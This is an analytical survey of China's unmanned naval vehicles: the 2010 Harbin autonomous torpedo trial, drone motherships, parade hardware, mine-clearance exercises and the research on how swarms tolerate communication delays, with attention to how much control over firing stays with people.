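### The Harbin torpedo trial

The Harbin trial took place in 2010 and became public in July 2021, when Liang Guolong and colleagues described it in the *Journal of Harbin Engineering University*. The South China Morning Post's *China reveals secret programme of unmanned drone submarines dating back to 1990s*, the fullest account, reports that the military funded the project and partially declassified it.

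The vehicle patrolled about 10 m below the surface on a predetermined route. The researchers had set up a mock submarine that reproduced the noise of a real one. When its sonar picked up the sound, the vehicle switched to combat mode and circled in a hexagonal pattern, pointing its sonar arrays towards different sources of noise. Its software tried to filter out background noise and identify the target. The vehicle then fired one torpedo, without an explosive charge, and hit the mock submarine.

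The newspaper does not explain the hexagon, but a standard reason to manoeuvre this way is to work out how far away a target is. A sonar that only listens can measure the direction of a sound fairly well but not its distance. If a vehicle hears a stationary target directly to one side, moves 500 m straight ahead and finds that the direction has changed by 10 degrees, the target is 500 / tan 10°, or about 2.8 km, from where the vehicle started. A one-degree error in that change would shift the estimate to 2.6 or 3.2 km. A moving target is harder to locate. At 4 knots the vehicle needs about four minutes to cover 500 m, and a submarine making 10 knots travels more than a kilometre in that time. Several legs in different directions help the software separate the target's movement from the vehicle's own.

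Two vehicles 500 m apart could take both bearings at once and avoid much of this delay. They would have to exchange the bearings by sound, but a bearing and a time fit into a few bytes. This is one of the more practical reasons to use submerged vehicles in groups.

Liang compared the unmanned vehicle with a crewed submarine, where sonar operators adjust the equipment and help judge what a contact is, and the captain makes the final decision. On an unmanned vehicle, Liang wrote, every subsystem "must have completely independent decision-making capabilities". The paper described the test as China's first attempt to simulate tracking and sinking a submarine "with the complete absence of humans in an open environment".

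People had still made most of the important choices. They set the route, decided what a target should sound like and allowed the vehicle to fire. This was prior authorisation, with the release left to the vehicle. Permission was easy to give because the team had supplied the target and knew that nobody was aboard.

### What the press added

The trial's location is the least certain detail, because Liang and colleagues did not give a precise one. The South China Morning Post inferred from partial coordinates on a map in their paper that the trial took place off Fujian province, "in or near the Taiwan Strait". Later coverage presented this inference with more certainty. DroneDJ's *China develops a fully autonomous underwater attack drone* (2021), for example, attributes the location to the researchers themselves. The newspaper may well be right, since Fujian's coast runs along the strait, but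 the political meaning that many readers found in the location depends on the newspaper's reading of the map.

Press coverage also simplified the human role. Futurism's *China developed autonomous killer robot submarines* says that the vehicle acted without "human oversight, control, or intervention". The passages quoted from the paper support the claim that nobody told the vehicle to shoot, but they don't establish that nobody was watching or that the team could not stop the run. The team had removed the torpedo's charge for safety and might also have kept an abort command.

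The newspaper's account is inconsistent about swarms. Near the start, Liang and colleagues say that the vehicles work mostly alone and could patrol in packs after technical upgrades. Towards the end, the newspaper describes the vehicles as already improved so that they can move as a fleet and attack one target from several positions at once. This second passage could describe existing equipment, a design goal or something in between. The newspaper gives no date, number of vehicles or test result for it, or for the suggestion that a variant could wait on the seabed until a war began.

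Some observers doubt that the torpedo existed. The War Zone's *China Tested An AI-Controlled Submarine-Hunting Underwater Drone A Decade Ago* reports the objections of David Hambling, a technology writer at Forbes. Hambling thought a university was unlikely to handle a weapon in early development tests, and suggested that the launch may have been a simulation. He also could not find the paper in the journal's online listings, and pointed out that the same newspaper had earlier reported on extraordinary Chinese weapons, including a laser assault rifle, that never materialised.

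The first objection is weaker than it looks because Harbin has long-standing ties to the armed forces and, as The War Zone notes, Chinese civilian institutes often take part in military research. The missing listing matters more because without it, outsiders could not check the newspaper's summary against the original. The paper could still exist, since a journal might leave a sensitive article out of its public index.

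The general programme is better supported than the torpedo shot. *Leviathan Wakes*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, records that Harbin began developing its "Smart Water" series of underwater vehicles in 1991, which agrees with the newspaper's date for the start of the project. The shot is harder to reconcile with other evidence because a full-size torpedo needs a large vehicle, and China's best-known large design, the HSU-001, did not appear in public until 2019. A small torpedo would remove this difficulty, but the newspaper does not give the size of the torpedo or the vehicle.

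Even if every detail is correct, hitting one mock submarine is a modest test of target recognition. The sea contains merchant ships, fishing boats, whales and friendly submarines, and the account mentions no decoy or neutral vessel that the software had to reject. Suppose that one contact in 100 is an enemy submarine, and that the software correctly classifies 95% of enemy submarines and 95% of other contacts. It will wrongly flag about five of the 99 other contacts, so only about one alarm in six will be real. CSET, writing after the disclosure, judged that the recognition systems in modern autonomous vehicles could not reliably detect underwater targets, "let alone engage them in combat".

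China also did not invent weapons that fire at a sound without human approval. The War Zone compares the Harbin vehicle with Hammerhead, an American mine then in development, which can wait for months before it launches a torpedo at a submarine. Unlike a mine, an armed vehicle can move away from where people put it and still be authorised to fire.

### Groups at sea

Chinese underwater vehicles operate at sea in some numbers, but that does not mean they work together. Indonesian fishermen have been pulling up Chinese gliders since 2018, according to CSET. A glider is a slow vehicle that moves by changing its buoyancy and surfaces from time to time to send its data to shore stations or ships. Each one can do this without knowing where the others are. *從「新質戰鬥力」檢視共軍水下作戰能力進程* (羅 and 陳, 2026), published in a Taiwanese navy journal, concludes that China's military has moved from testing underwater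 drones to deploying them. CSET described an earlier stage, when most of the vehicles were still experiments and prototypes. The 2026 conclusion concerns unmanned vehicles as a whole, though, and does not by itself establish that they fight or search as swarms.

Chinese researchers were still working on the separate parts in 2025 and 2026. *Forward-looking-sonar-based recognition and tracking method*, by Xu, Yin and colleagues at Harbin (2026), addresses the difficulty vehicles in formation have in tracking a small object from long range to close quarters. The researchers use imaging sonar, which builds a picture from echoes and so works in water too dark or cloudy for a camera. One of the researchers is also affiliated with the 710 Research Institute, a state shipbuilding institute that, according to CSET, makes sea mines and underwater vehicles.

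*Simulation of Anti-Submarine Warfare Model of Unmanned Undersea Vehicles* (Cao, Shi and colleagues, 2025), from Northwestern Polytechnical University, describes a computer simulation of an attack on a submarine from launch to strike. The user supplies the positions of both sides and the acoustic conditions. The model includes wire guidance, which sends signals through a cable rather than by sound. A cable could keep a person involved until late in an attack, but it would tie the vehicle to whatever launched it. Dozens of vehicles trailing cables would also be hard to keep untangled, so the method suits a single weapon better than a swarm.

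Reviews from the same period treat cooperation and independent control as unfinished work. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Research Status and Development Trends of Deep-sea Unmanned Equipment Control System*, list coordination between several machines as a common challenge in the field. For large vehicles, Yan, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Review of multidisciplinary design optimization and development for large-scale UUVs*, single out the problem of autonomous control where both observation and communication are poor. Of these two conditions, a pool in Xi'an has only the poor communication.

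### Many vehicles or a weapon, but not both

| | Harbin, 2010 | Xi'an, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 1 | 116 |
| Place | Open water, probably off Fujian | Outdoor swimming pool |
| Distance | No figure | More than 500 m in about 34 minutes |
| Main sensor | Sonar | Camera |
| Link between vehicles | None needed | None reported; formation by sight |
| Target | Mock submarine making submarine noise | None |
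| Weapon | One practice torpedo; Hambling suspects a simulated launch | None |
| Settled by people beforehand | Route, type of target, permission to fire | Route |
| Left to the software | Detection, identification, tracking, release | Steering and keeping formation |
| Evidence | Journal paper, mainly through the South China Morning Post | Guinness certification with outside witnesses |

Neither trial combined a swarm with a decision to fire, and Liang describes coordinated attacks but offers no trial to support the description. The Xi'an vehicles are too small to arm for such a test. Even a light anti-submarine torpedo weighs more than 200 kg, about 40 times as much as a TH-618. A combined test would need much larger vehicles spaced far beyond camera range, so they would again have to communicate by sound.

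Ma and colleagues regard the torpedo-attack decision as a precondition for autonomous combat between swarms, so the Harbin problem comes before the Xi'an one. That order makes sense because adding vehicles does not necessarily make the decision more reliable. If three vehicles each classify 95% of contacts correctly, make their mistakes independently and fire only when at least two agree, false alarms fall from 5% to about 0.7%. With one submarine among 100 contacts, more than half of the alarms would then be real, compared with one in six for a single vehicle. But three vehicles running the same software and hearing the same misleading noise will probably make the same mistake. In the worst case, their agreement adds nothing and they may fire three torpedoes instead of one.

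A combined trial may already have taken place in secret. Harbin's test was not made public for 11 years.

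## Motherships and unmanned vessels seen in naval use

China has underwater vehicles much larger than those in the Xi'an pool, which were too small to carry a torpedo. Eight large ones appeared in Beijing's military parade in September 2025, and the navy is testing two submarine-sized types off the island of Hainan. In autumn 2026 analysts found two ships that look designed to carry them. Much of the evidence comes from satellite images, amateur video and state television, which reveal more about hulls than about software.

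### The Zhu Hai Yun

China's first mothership for unmanned vehicles was, by the official account, a civilian research ship, the *Zhu Hai Yun* ("Zhuhai Cloud"). It was launched in Guangzhou on 18 May 2022, according to China Daily's *Zhu Hai Yun smart unmanned vessel begins sea trials* (2022), and began work from Zhuhai in January 2023. It is 88.5 m long and displaces about 2,000 tonnes, with a top speed of 18 knots and a most economical speed of 13. The ship belongs to a marine laboratory owned by the city of Zhuhai and run by Sun Yat-sen University.

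An operator can also steer the ship remotely, and in open water its software can steer it. The limit to open water suggests that people take over in harbours and busy channels. An early trial of fully autonomous sailing lasted 12 hours, according to China Daily, long enough to cover 156 nautical miles at 13 knots. *Skirting the Shores*, a study by the Washington research centre CSIS, says the ship's software reportedly lets it operate "for extended periods" without human intervention, but gives no duration.

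The deck has room for more than 50 aerial, surface and underwater drones, which the crew can control from the ship. Sources disagree about how wide an area of sea the drones can cover together. Baird Maritime's *VESSEL REVIEW* gives 54 nautical miles (100 km), while CSIS gives 160 km (about 100 miles), so somebody may have confused kilometres with miles.

Even by the smaller figure, the outermost boats are 50 km from the ship, well beyond the roughly 26 km at which a ship's antenna can reach a small boat in the earlier example. One of the ship's drones could relay the signal by hovering at about 110 m. A sound signal would take 33 seconds to reach an underwater vehicle at the same distance, if it arrived at all.

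The ship's declared purposes are civilian. South China Morning Post's *China's world-first drone carrier is a new 'marine species'* cites a Chinese science newspaper that lists disaster prevention, environmental monitoring and offshore wind farm maintenance among them. Yunzhou, which helped design the ship, uses the phrase "unmanned ship swarm" (无人船艇集群) to describe how such vehicles could work together on surveys.

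In late 2023 the *Zhu Hai Yun* sailed around Taiwan, staying near the edge of the zone that extends 24 nautical miles from the coast. Using ship-tracking data, CSIS found only two other Chinese research ships since 2015 that had worked off Taiwan's east coast and did not appear to be passing through or surveying for minerals. CSIS thinks the route could have let the ship gather information about Taiwanese bases, but says the purpose of the voyage is unknown. On a later trip, the Philippine Coast Guard saw the ship near Balagtas Reef more than five weeks after it had left Guangdong. The coast guard suspected illegal research and warned that the ship could map submarine routes or lay "smart mines", according to Kharon, a firm that investigates sanctions risks.

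Kharon and CSIS both document links to the armed forces. CSIS has a satellite image of the unfinished ship moored beside an anti-submarine corvette, but this is weak evidence because a yard that builds both kinds of ship will sometimes moor them together. Kharon's findings about Yunzhou are more relevant to swarms. The company has a licence to make military products and holds at least ten joint patents with the laboratory, some on tasks for groups of drones. Its founder, Zhang Yunfei, is the laboratory's chief scientist. So the people developing the ship's group software also work for military customers, but neither Kharon nor CSIS reports that the ship ran its drones as a swarm on either voyage.

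The *Zhu Hai Yun* belongs to a large research fleet whose movements have drawn suspicion. In *China’s Weaponization of Dual-Use Research Vessels for Undersea Data Dominance*, Macias, Chang and colleagues (2026) compared more than 200 research ships from China and 47 other countries. They found that the Chinese ships spent a significantly larger share of their time on the high seas near critical infrastructure, including undersea cables. Macias and colleagues treat this as preparation for possible sabotage. Position data can show where the ships went but may not show why, because a ship looking for a cable and one looking for fish may follow similar tracks.

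### Two ships for submarine-sized vehicles

The two types of vehicle on test off Hainan are about 35 and 45 m long. Analysts call them XXLUUVs, for "extra-extra-large" unmanned underwater vehicles. Sullivan (2026) reports in *Uncrewed and Undersea* that China's state shipbuilding group claims a range of 3,000 nautical miles submerged and 10,000 on the surface. The group has displayed models with torpedoes, mines and smaller drones, but Sullivan finds little or no sign that the vehicles on test are armed. The independent submarine analyst H I Sutton thinks both types probably are.

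Other ships and harbour rules make vehicles this large hard to operate in port, so the testers put each one in a floating dock, tow the dock out to sea and flood it to release the vehicle. The whole dock has to flood at once, so a crew cannot repair one vehicle in it while launching another.

*China's New Giant Submarine Drone Mothership* (Sutton, 2026) identified a ship at the Hudong-Zhonghua yard in Shanghai that would remove this limit. It has a well at the stern, like a landing ship, but the well has no floor. In Sutton's reading, the crew moves a vehicle from a dry hangar onto a large cradle, and 12 vertical arms lower the cradle through the bottom of the ship until the vehicle can leave. The crew reverses these steps to recover it. The other vehicles stay dry in the hangar, where technicians can work on them.

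A smaller ship with the same general layout appeared in Guangzhou in October. *Second Possible Chinese UUV Mothership Appears in Guangzhou* (Luck, 2026) is based on stills from two short videos on the Chinese social network Weibo. Tools for detecting AI-generated images suggested that the videos were genuine, though Luck could not rule out some retouching.

| | Visible in the images | Inferred by analysts |
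|---|---|---|
| Stern | An open well and vertical lifting arms on both ships; no floor in the Shanghai well, and a large cradle beside that ship | Crews lower vehicles through the hull and lift them back |
| Hangar | An enclosed space ahead of the well, about 95 by 17 m on the Shanghai ship | Room for two to four of the largest vehicles, or more small ones |
| Size | About 205 m in Shanghai; 150 to 180 m in Guangzhou | The smaller ship can probably carry as many vehicles |
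| State | Both unfinished; scaffolding and no sensors or communications equipment on the Guangzhou ship | A tender that repairs vehicles and launches them on missions, or a ship for trials |

Simple arithmetic supports the estimate of four vehicles. Sullivan puts the width of the largest type at about 5 m. Two 45 m vehicles end to end take up 90 m of the hangar's 95 m length, and two side by side take up 10 m of its 17 m width, which leaves room for people and tools. A third row would fit in theory, but would leave only 2 m of the width free. *China’s Innovative new Uncrewed Submarine Mothership* (Sutton, 2026) gives a more cautious range of two to four.

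The cradle is the best evidence of what the ships are for. Sutton's *Second Chinese Uncrewed Submarine Mothership* (2026) puts the slot for it on the Guangzhou ship at 58 by 7 m. That is far larger than a rescue or research submersible needs, but it would fit a vehicle 45 m long and 5 m wide with a metre to spare on each side. Trevithick's *New Evidence China Is Building A Massive Mothership For Drone Submarines* (2026) also points to the cradle beside the Shanghai ship. According to ChinaTechNews' *China's Potential Mothership for Underwater Drones Sparks Speculation* (2026), a second imagery analyst, working for the South China Morning Post, independently noticed the cradle and the missing floor. Both analysts looked at the same images, so their agreement makes a misreading less likely but does not add a second piece of evidence.

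As of September, no Chinese authority had confirmed any of this. Honrada (2026), in *China pairs undersea drone mothership with multidomain war vision*, noted that month that nobody had fully ruled out civilian or research uses. A research use has a precedent, since a 2025 Chinese plan for deep-sea research included a ship with a similar lift. However, that design was smaller and kept its submersible on an open deck, and Sutton finds a civilian or research explanation unconvincing for a ship with such a big enclosed hangar. The hangar alone does not prove a naval purpose, because scientists also want to keep equipment dry. But China is testing vehicles that fit the cradle, and nobody has identified a research submersible of that size. A naval purpose is by far the most likely, even if a shipbuilding company owns and runs the ships, which Sutton does not rule out.

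The purpose of the Guangzhou ship is more settled than its length or builder. Luck estimated its length at about 150 m, while Sutton put it at 180 m eight days later. Luck also treated the builder as unconfirmed, but Rogoway (2026), in *Second Chinese Submarine Drone Mothership Emerges*, named Guangzhou Shipyard International. InternetUA's Ukrainian summary of Rogoway's article mentions a satellite image of 2 October that shows the ship at that yard, which would confirm the builder. Sutton does not know whether the two ships are competing designs or the start of a fleet that several yards are building.

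### What a mothership changes for the people in charge

A mothership lets an officer brief an unmanned vehicle closer to its patrol area. A vehicle travelling alone at 5 knots would reach an area 1,500 nautical miles from port twelve and a half days after its briefing. If a mothership carried it to within 100 nautical miles of the area and an officer briefed it there, it would arrive 20 hours after its briefing. The vehicle acts on prior authorisation in both cases, but the officer on the ship has much more recent information, including whether a war has started.

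The crew can also change the task, area and target type before each trip. When a vehicle returns, technicians can copy its full sonar recordings, which would take far too long to send through water. They can check what the software identified as a submarine and correct the software before they rearm the vehicle. This gives people more control over the next mission.

The ship helps much less once a vehicle has left. If the acoustic link works out to 20 km, a vehicle moving at 5 knots goes out of range after a little over two hours. A submerged voyage of 3,000 nautical miles at that speed takes 600 hours, or 25 days. If the ship waits at the launch point, the two can communicate for about two hours at the start and two at the end, less than 1% of the voyage. The rest of the time, the vehicle is as cut off as one launched from a pier. The same applies to a vehicle that a mother vessel leaves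 to wait in ambush, an idea that appears in Chinese naval studies.

With up to four vehicles heading in different directions, the ship could stay close to only one. A powerful low-frequency transmitter might carry a recall order much further than 20 km, since the order needs only a few bytes. But anyone else in range with a hydrophone would hear it too, and the crew might not know whether the vehicle had received it. A vehicle can also surface and contact a satellite, but it doesn't need a mothership for that.

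### A large target

One objection to such a ship is that an enemy would find and sink it. Honrada cites experts who think its size makes it highly vulnerable in open conflict. A later article, *China's new drone mothership targets US undersea edge* (Honrada, 2026), adds that an opponent could track the ship on radar and so work out where its hidden vehicles are.

Tracking a mothership helps most in the first hours after it launches a vehicle. A vehicle that leaves at 5 knots in an unknown direction is within a circle of about 270 square kilometres after one hour. After a day the circle covers about 155,000 square kilometres, an area larger than England. An opponent who sees the launch and has submarines or aircraft nearby may catch the vehicle, but learning of the launch a day later helps little. The return is riskier for the vehicle because it has to meet the ship at an agreed place, and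 an enemy can follow the ship there.

The ship could be useful even if it did not survive long, because it could launch its vehicles during a crisis, before any shooting, and withdraw. The vehicles have a claimed submerged range of 3,000 nautical miles, so they could then return to a Chinese port by themselves. The ship is less suitable as a base for a long war, because one hit could destroy the hangar, the spare weapons and up to four vehicles.

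Losing the ship would also reduce human control over the vehicles already at sea. They would keep their last orders, and the ship's crew could no longer collect their reports or change their instructions. Unless their permission to attack expires automatically, sinking the ship would remove one of the few ways to stop them. Before firing, an opponent would want to know whether the permission expires, but could not tell from outside.

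### The 2025 parade

Defence Blog's *China displays new unmanned warships* quotes, in English, an official description of the unmanned boats in the September 2025 parade. The description lists covert deployment and blockade, "autonomous detection and identification, and networked swarm attacks". Chinese state media added that the boats had completed sea trials.

In the English version, "autonomous" applies to finding and identifying a target, while the attack is "networked". Boats that share target data and attack together are networked whether or not a person approves each shot, so the wording does not show who decides to fire. The phrase is good evidence that the navy wants armed swarms, but it does not establish that these boats had ever carried out a swarm attack, even in an exercise.

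The parade included two types of underwater vehicle. Sullivan counts at least three HSU-100s, each about 15 m long and apparently meant for reconnaissance, and five AJX002s. The AJX002 is 18 to 20 m long but only about 1 m across. It has a quiet pump-jet instead of an ordinary propeller, four lugs for lifting it by crane, and batteries that take up about half the hull. Analysts estimate its range at 1,000 nautical miles or more, a distance that would take over eight days at 5 knots.

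Sullivan calls all eight vehicles operational and concludes that China has more of this class than all other navies combined. The count is sound, but a vehicle on a lorry may be in regular service, a prototype or even an empty shell. Sullivan's comparison therefore assumes that all eight are operational, which a parade cannot show. The tests off Hainan and the two motherships make it easier to believe that the wider programme is real.

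The AJX002 is a minelayer, according to official Chinese commentary that Sullivan cites. Of these vessels, it is the clearest case of a weapon that needs no communications link. A person chooses where to lay the mines and what should set them off, and the vehicle delivers them. Each mine then explodes or doesn't according to its settings, perhaps weeks later. Navies have authorised weapons in advance this way for well over a century. The vehicle's software has to navigate accurately, because a mine in the wrong channel could sink the wrong ship, but it doesn't have to recognise a target.

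### Minesweepers near Jiangmen

Mine clearance provides the best view of unmanned vessels working with Chinese naval crews. Joaquin Camarena, a former US Marine Corps intelligence analyst, describes an exercise near Jiangmen, west of Macau, in an article for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute. He dates it only to June, but it included boats with mine-destroying charges that China first showed at the 2025 parade, so it took place in June 2026.

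The navy's 10th Minesweeping Squadron trained by day and night, and under electronic interference. Its crews looked for dummy mines by eye and with underwater vehicles, dropped depth charges and fired cannon at targets. At least one Type 529, an older unmanned minesweeping boat, took part under the control of the crewed minesweeper *Kaiping*. At least two of the newer boats carried the depth charges.

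A crew on a nearby ship controlled the boat, which makes the human role clearer here than in any other event in this survey of naval use. Going by Camarena's account, this was an ordinary working arrangement and not a swarm. Several unmanned vessels worked in the same area, but Camarena does not describe them dividing up tasks or reacting to one another.

Mines suit this arrangement because they stay put. Even if an underwater vehicle needs 13 minutes to send a sonar image by sound, the mine will be in the same place when the order to destroy it arrives. A submarine would have moved several kilometres in that time. Crews can therefore keep the decision to destroy a mine for themselves with little disadvantage, so how they clear mines is a poor guide to what the navy would do in a fight against ships.

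China's military press describes the wider aim as having humans guide strategy while machines carry out tactics. It also says that unmanned boats could act on their own where the danger to crews is high. Camarena doubts the navy will find this easy. Another unit, the 11th Minesweeping Squadron, struggled to learn its new drones and command system, and its training plan included lessons on keeping decisions about drones under Communist Party guidance. Camarena regards party control as an obstacle to using the technology well. It is also a reason to expect commanders to be reluctant to hand decisions to software, at least where they have a working link.

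### Boats with seats

Clearer pictures of another new mine-warfare boat emerged in October 2026. Sutton (2026), in *Chinese Mine Warfare Surface Drone (USV)*, traces the boat to social media posts from August 2025. It has exercised alongside the Type 529, which Sutton expects it to replace. It is smaller than the mine-warfare type in the parade, but both have a cockpit, a remote-controlled gun mount, and a stern frame for launching sonar equipment or underwater vehicles.

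The cockpit lets a crew take the boat through a harbour, train aboard it or bring it home after a fault, and Sutton notes that builders around the world fit such boats with one. But it also means that a photograph of the boat at sea is not evidence of unmanned operation. Similarly, the gun's appearance doesn't show whether a person or software controls it. "Remote" usually means that someone aims and fires the gun from a screen, but software could control the same mount.

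The boats in the year's most swarm-like footage also have cockpits, so crews may have been steering them. In July 2026 a video spread on Chinese social media of several small camouflaged boats racing in formation near the coast. 万尊之君, a blogger whose post the news site China.com republished, identifies them as a type from the 2025 parade that can switch between crewed and unmanned operation. The blogger puts their displacement at only 30 to 40 tonnes and concludes that they have reached batch production. Several boats of one type do suggest more than a lone prototype, but a small trial series would look the same, and a blogger's guess is weak evidence of production. The formation is even weaker evidence of a swarm, since naval crews have steered fast boats in formation for generations.

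*China's Mysterious Trimaran Is An Ultra-Modular Uncrewed Arsenal Ship* (Rogoway, 2026) compares satellite images of a three-hulled vessel about 55 m long, at a Shanghai yard, with a model shown at the Zhuhai airshow in December 2026. The model has two gun turrets and bays for containers of missiles and drones. Rogoway concludes that the ship is uncrewed, though the model may show a later and larger version. If the ship is uncrewed, nobody aboard can approve a shot. Either a person orders the weapons to fire by radio or satellite, or software fires them under permission given earlier. The ship's builders may have provided for both.

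### Ten days at sea, and months

The voyage of the "6081", the 45 m test boat, from Zhoushan to Hainan and back is the best public evidence of how long a Chinese unmanned boat can keep going. China Daily's *Unmanned vessel sets milestone* (2026), published in July, reports that the boat covered 4,206 km in 248 hours, a little over ten days, which works out to an average speed of about 9 knots. It met fog, high seas and heavy traffic on the way.

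Its developer, Beikun Intelligence, reports that the software begins to avoid other ships within 3.7 km and stays at least 0.55 km away from them. If the boat is doing 9 knots and meets a ship coming the other way at 15 knots, the two cover 3.7 km in about five minutes, which is easily enough time for an operator with a satellite link to react. The software did spare people ten days of tedious watchkeeping.

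China Daily's figure of 96.57% for self-steering refers to time, not distance. The newspaper does not explain who took over for the remaining eight and a half hours or why, though harbours are the most likely reason. It also does not say whether people ashore were monitoring the boat during the other 239 hours, which they could have done while it steered itself. The voyage involved a single boat, with a developer's reputation at stake, and it provides evidence of endurance but not of coordination or weapons use.

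Underwater gliders can stay at sea far longer. The Sea Wing (*Haiyi*), from the Shenyang Institute of Automation, can work for months and has a top speed of about 1 knot, according to Sullivan. CSET records that fishermen have caught Chinese gliders as far south as the Java Sea. Unlike pictures, these catches are physical proof that the gliders were in those waters, thousands of kilometres from China, and an engineer with the right tools could open one and perhaps read its memory.

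People ashore can also redirect a glider during a long mission by sending it a new route whenever it surfaces to report. This suits ocean science and slow surveillance, where decisions can wait until the next surfacing. Sullivan thinks gliders are too slow and small to be effective except in large groups or "swarms", but the word seems to refer here to their numbers rather than to any coordination between them.

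The gliders' main purpose is to collect ocean data, and Sullivan finds it hard to tell how far the navy also uses them. Temperature and salt content affect how sound travels underwater, so the same measurements are useful to both fisheries scientists and submarine commanders, and the glider itself would not show which of them was using it.

### What outsiders can see

Hulls are hard to hide, but their size can remain uncertain. The two estimates for the Guangzhou mothership differ by 30 m. Repeated images give a minimum count of vessels and a rough idea of how fast the yards are working. Tracking data or a developer's log can establish endurance. The presence or absence of a cockpit or bridge indicates whether a person could be aboard, and sometimes rules it out.

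To identify swarm behaviour, an observer would need to watch a group of boats for long enough to see how it copes with a breakdown, which a photograph cannot show. Radio signals would also help, because traffic mainly between the boats suggests that they coordinate among themselves, while a steady stream to and from the shore suggests remote control. Foreign navies probably collect such signals around Chinese exercises but seldom publish them.

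Even those navies cannot observe the rules for firing. Of two identical boats, one could run software that requires an operator's order to fire, and the other could run software that fires when its classifier's confidence is high enough. They would look the same from a satellite and behave the same during a peaceful patrol. A technician could also remove the first boat's need for an order overnight by changing a setting.

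## Engineering papers on keeping a swarm together

Chinese engineers publish a good deal about their swarm software, which satellite images cannot show. Much of this work deals with how the members of a swarm can agree on where they are and who does what. This is difficult because they can exchange few messages, some of which arrive late or not at all, and because wind, waves and currents push each vehicle off course differently.

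### The problem as Chinese reviews describe it

In their 2021 review, Xie and colleagues list six technologies that a maritime swarm needs: networks that the vehicles set up among themselves, a shared picture of the surroundings, task allocation, route planning, formation control and virtual testing. Most of the others depend on the first two. For example, if two boats have different locations for the same target, they will probably also calculate different answers about which of them should follow it.

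The review describes swarm operations as moving from concept to real equipment. However, Xie and colleagues' table of typical demonstrations combining air, surface and underwater vehicles contains only American, British and French projects. China may have run trials that they could not mention, so the absence of Chinese projects is weak evidence about what the navy had done by 2021. It does suggest that Chinese engineers had little public work to build on.

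A second review from that year, *Coordinated control of multiple unmanned surface vehicles* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2021), sorts control methods by what the boats follow: a route with a timetable, a path without one, or a target. These categories also roughly show how much people decide beforehand. A timetable sets where each boat should be at every moment, while boats that follow a target have to work out their own routes.

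The sea makes all of these harder. Cai and Li (2022), in *Development status and trend of autonomous operation for unmanned surface vehicle*, point out that satellite navigation can fail under interference. A boat can fall back on inertial navigation, which tracks position by adding up the boat's own movements, but the errors grow with time. The position a boat reports may therefore be wrong even before the link delays the report.

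*Development Overview and Inspiration of Collaborative Application of Heterogeneous Unmanned Clusters* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists 12 trials of mixed swarms, ten of them American, in a table that covers only foreign work. The team comes from the Naval Research Institute in Beijing, a PLA unit in Qingdao and the Naval University of Engineering, according to the journal record. They recommend combining sensor data from crewed and uncrewed vessels, improving decision software, training more in simulation and building decentralised swarms, in which the loss of any one vehicle would not stop the rest.

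Sun and colleagues also divide swarms into three types. Swarms with no autonomy coordinate in time and space without exchanging messages, much like the displays described earlier. Semi-autonomous swarms keep formation, use ground stations, satellites and links within the group, and have a person "on the loop". Fully autonomous swarms share out tasks over decentralised links, with the person "outside the loop" (人在回路外). The classification pairs greater autonomy with a smaller human role, and the overview's abstract lists full autonomy among the notable features of swarms. However, the classification covers swarms in general and does not mention weapons, so it is not a rule for firing them.

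By 2025 the research agenda had changed less than the demonstrations might suggest. In *Development Status and Key Techniques for Cross-domain Swarm of Maritime Unmanned Systems*, Yan and Guan (2025) still call the theory incomplete and say many problems urgently need solving. They treat control and communication together, which makes sense because a controller that works with instant messages can fail when messages are delayed.

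### Why a late message can break a formation

The simplest way for vehicles to agree is for each to correct towards its neighbours. Suppose that four vehicles want to line up abreast, and that x is how far forward each one is. The rule is

dxᵢ/dt = Σ a × (xⱼ(t − τ) − xᵢ(t − τ)),

where the sum runs over vehicle i's neighbours, a is the gain (how strongly a vehicle corrects) and τ is the delay. Other formations use the same rule with a fixed offset for each vehicle, as Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray (2007) show in *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems*.

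Olfati-Saber and Murray (2004), in *Consensus problems in networks of agents with switching topology and time-delays*, worked out how much delay this rule can stand. If the delay is the same on every link and the links work in both directions, the vehicles reach agreement from any starting position only if

τ < π / (2λ),

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the weighted network matrix. In plainer terms, λ is the rate at which the rule corrects the kind of disagreement it corrects fastest.

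With four fully linked vehicles and a gain of 0.05 per second, a vehicle 10 m ahead of the other three slows by 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 m/s for each of them, or 1.5 m/s in all. Each of the others speeds up by 0.5 m/s. The gap closes at 2 m/s, which is 0.2 of its length per second, so λ is 0.2. The limit is π / 0.4, or about 7.9 seconds.

Sound crosses 3 km of water in 2 seconds, well within the 7.9-second limit, but takes 10 seconds to cross 15 km, which is too long. At that distance a vehicle is still correcting for a gap that closed several seconds ago, so it overshoots, and its neighbours then react late to the overshoot. In this model the swings double in size about every 40 seconds, so a 10 m error grows to roughly 80 m in two minutes. With a delay of exactly 7.9 seconds, the vehicles would swing back and forth forever, with each correction arriving a quarter of a cycle late.

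Travel time is only part of the delay. *Sea Trial Validation of the ROS-DESERT Middleware with Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* reports a measured delay of about 1.5 seconds in a sea trial with two vehicles 960 m apart, although sound covers that distance in 0.64 seconds. The other 0.86 seconds presumably went on processing and sending the message. In the example, that extra delay would do no harm at 3 km.

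Taking turns to transmit makes the delay longer. The research fleet in *Low-cost Multi-agent Fleet for Acoustic Cooperative Localization Research* sends one message every 4 seconds. At that rate, four vehicles would each report every 16 seconds. At 3 km, a neighbour's position would be 2 seconds old when it arrived and 18 seconds old just before the next report. The formula assumes a fixed delay, so it does not strictly apply here, but a gain of 0.05 would be a poor choice. Bliman and Ferrari-Trecate's *Average consensus problems in networks of agents with delayed communications* derives conditions for delays that vary over time or differ between links.

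More links can also reduce the delay a swarm can tolerate. Ten fully linked vehicles with the same gain have a λ of 0.5 and a limit of only 3.1 seconds. If the ten form a ring and each listens to just two neighbours, the limit rises to 7.9 seconds, but they reach agreement much more slowly. Without any delay, the slowest errors to shrink take 36 seconds to halve, compared with 1.4 seconds in the full network. The limit is also 3.1 seconds when a command vehicle exchanges corrections with nine others that do not communicate with one another. Olfati-Saber and colleagues warn against such hubs for this reason. In one of their examples, a formation becomes unstable when one vehicle starts using the position of an additional neighbour.

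The 7.9-second limit applies only to this rule, in which a vehicle compares a neighbour's old position with an equally old reading of its own. This is the usual approach, according to *First and Second Order Consensus with Constant Uniform Delays* (2023). If vehicles use their own current positions instead, the group in this simple model will settle with any constant delay, though generally not on the average of its starting positions. Models that include the momentum of real vehicles have their own delay limits.

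### Ways to cope with late messages

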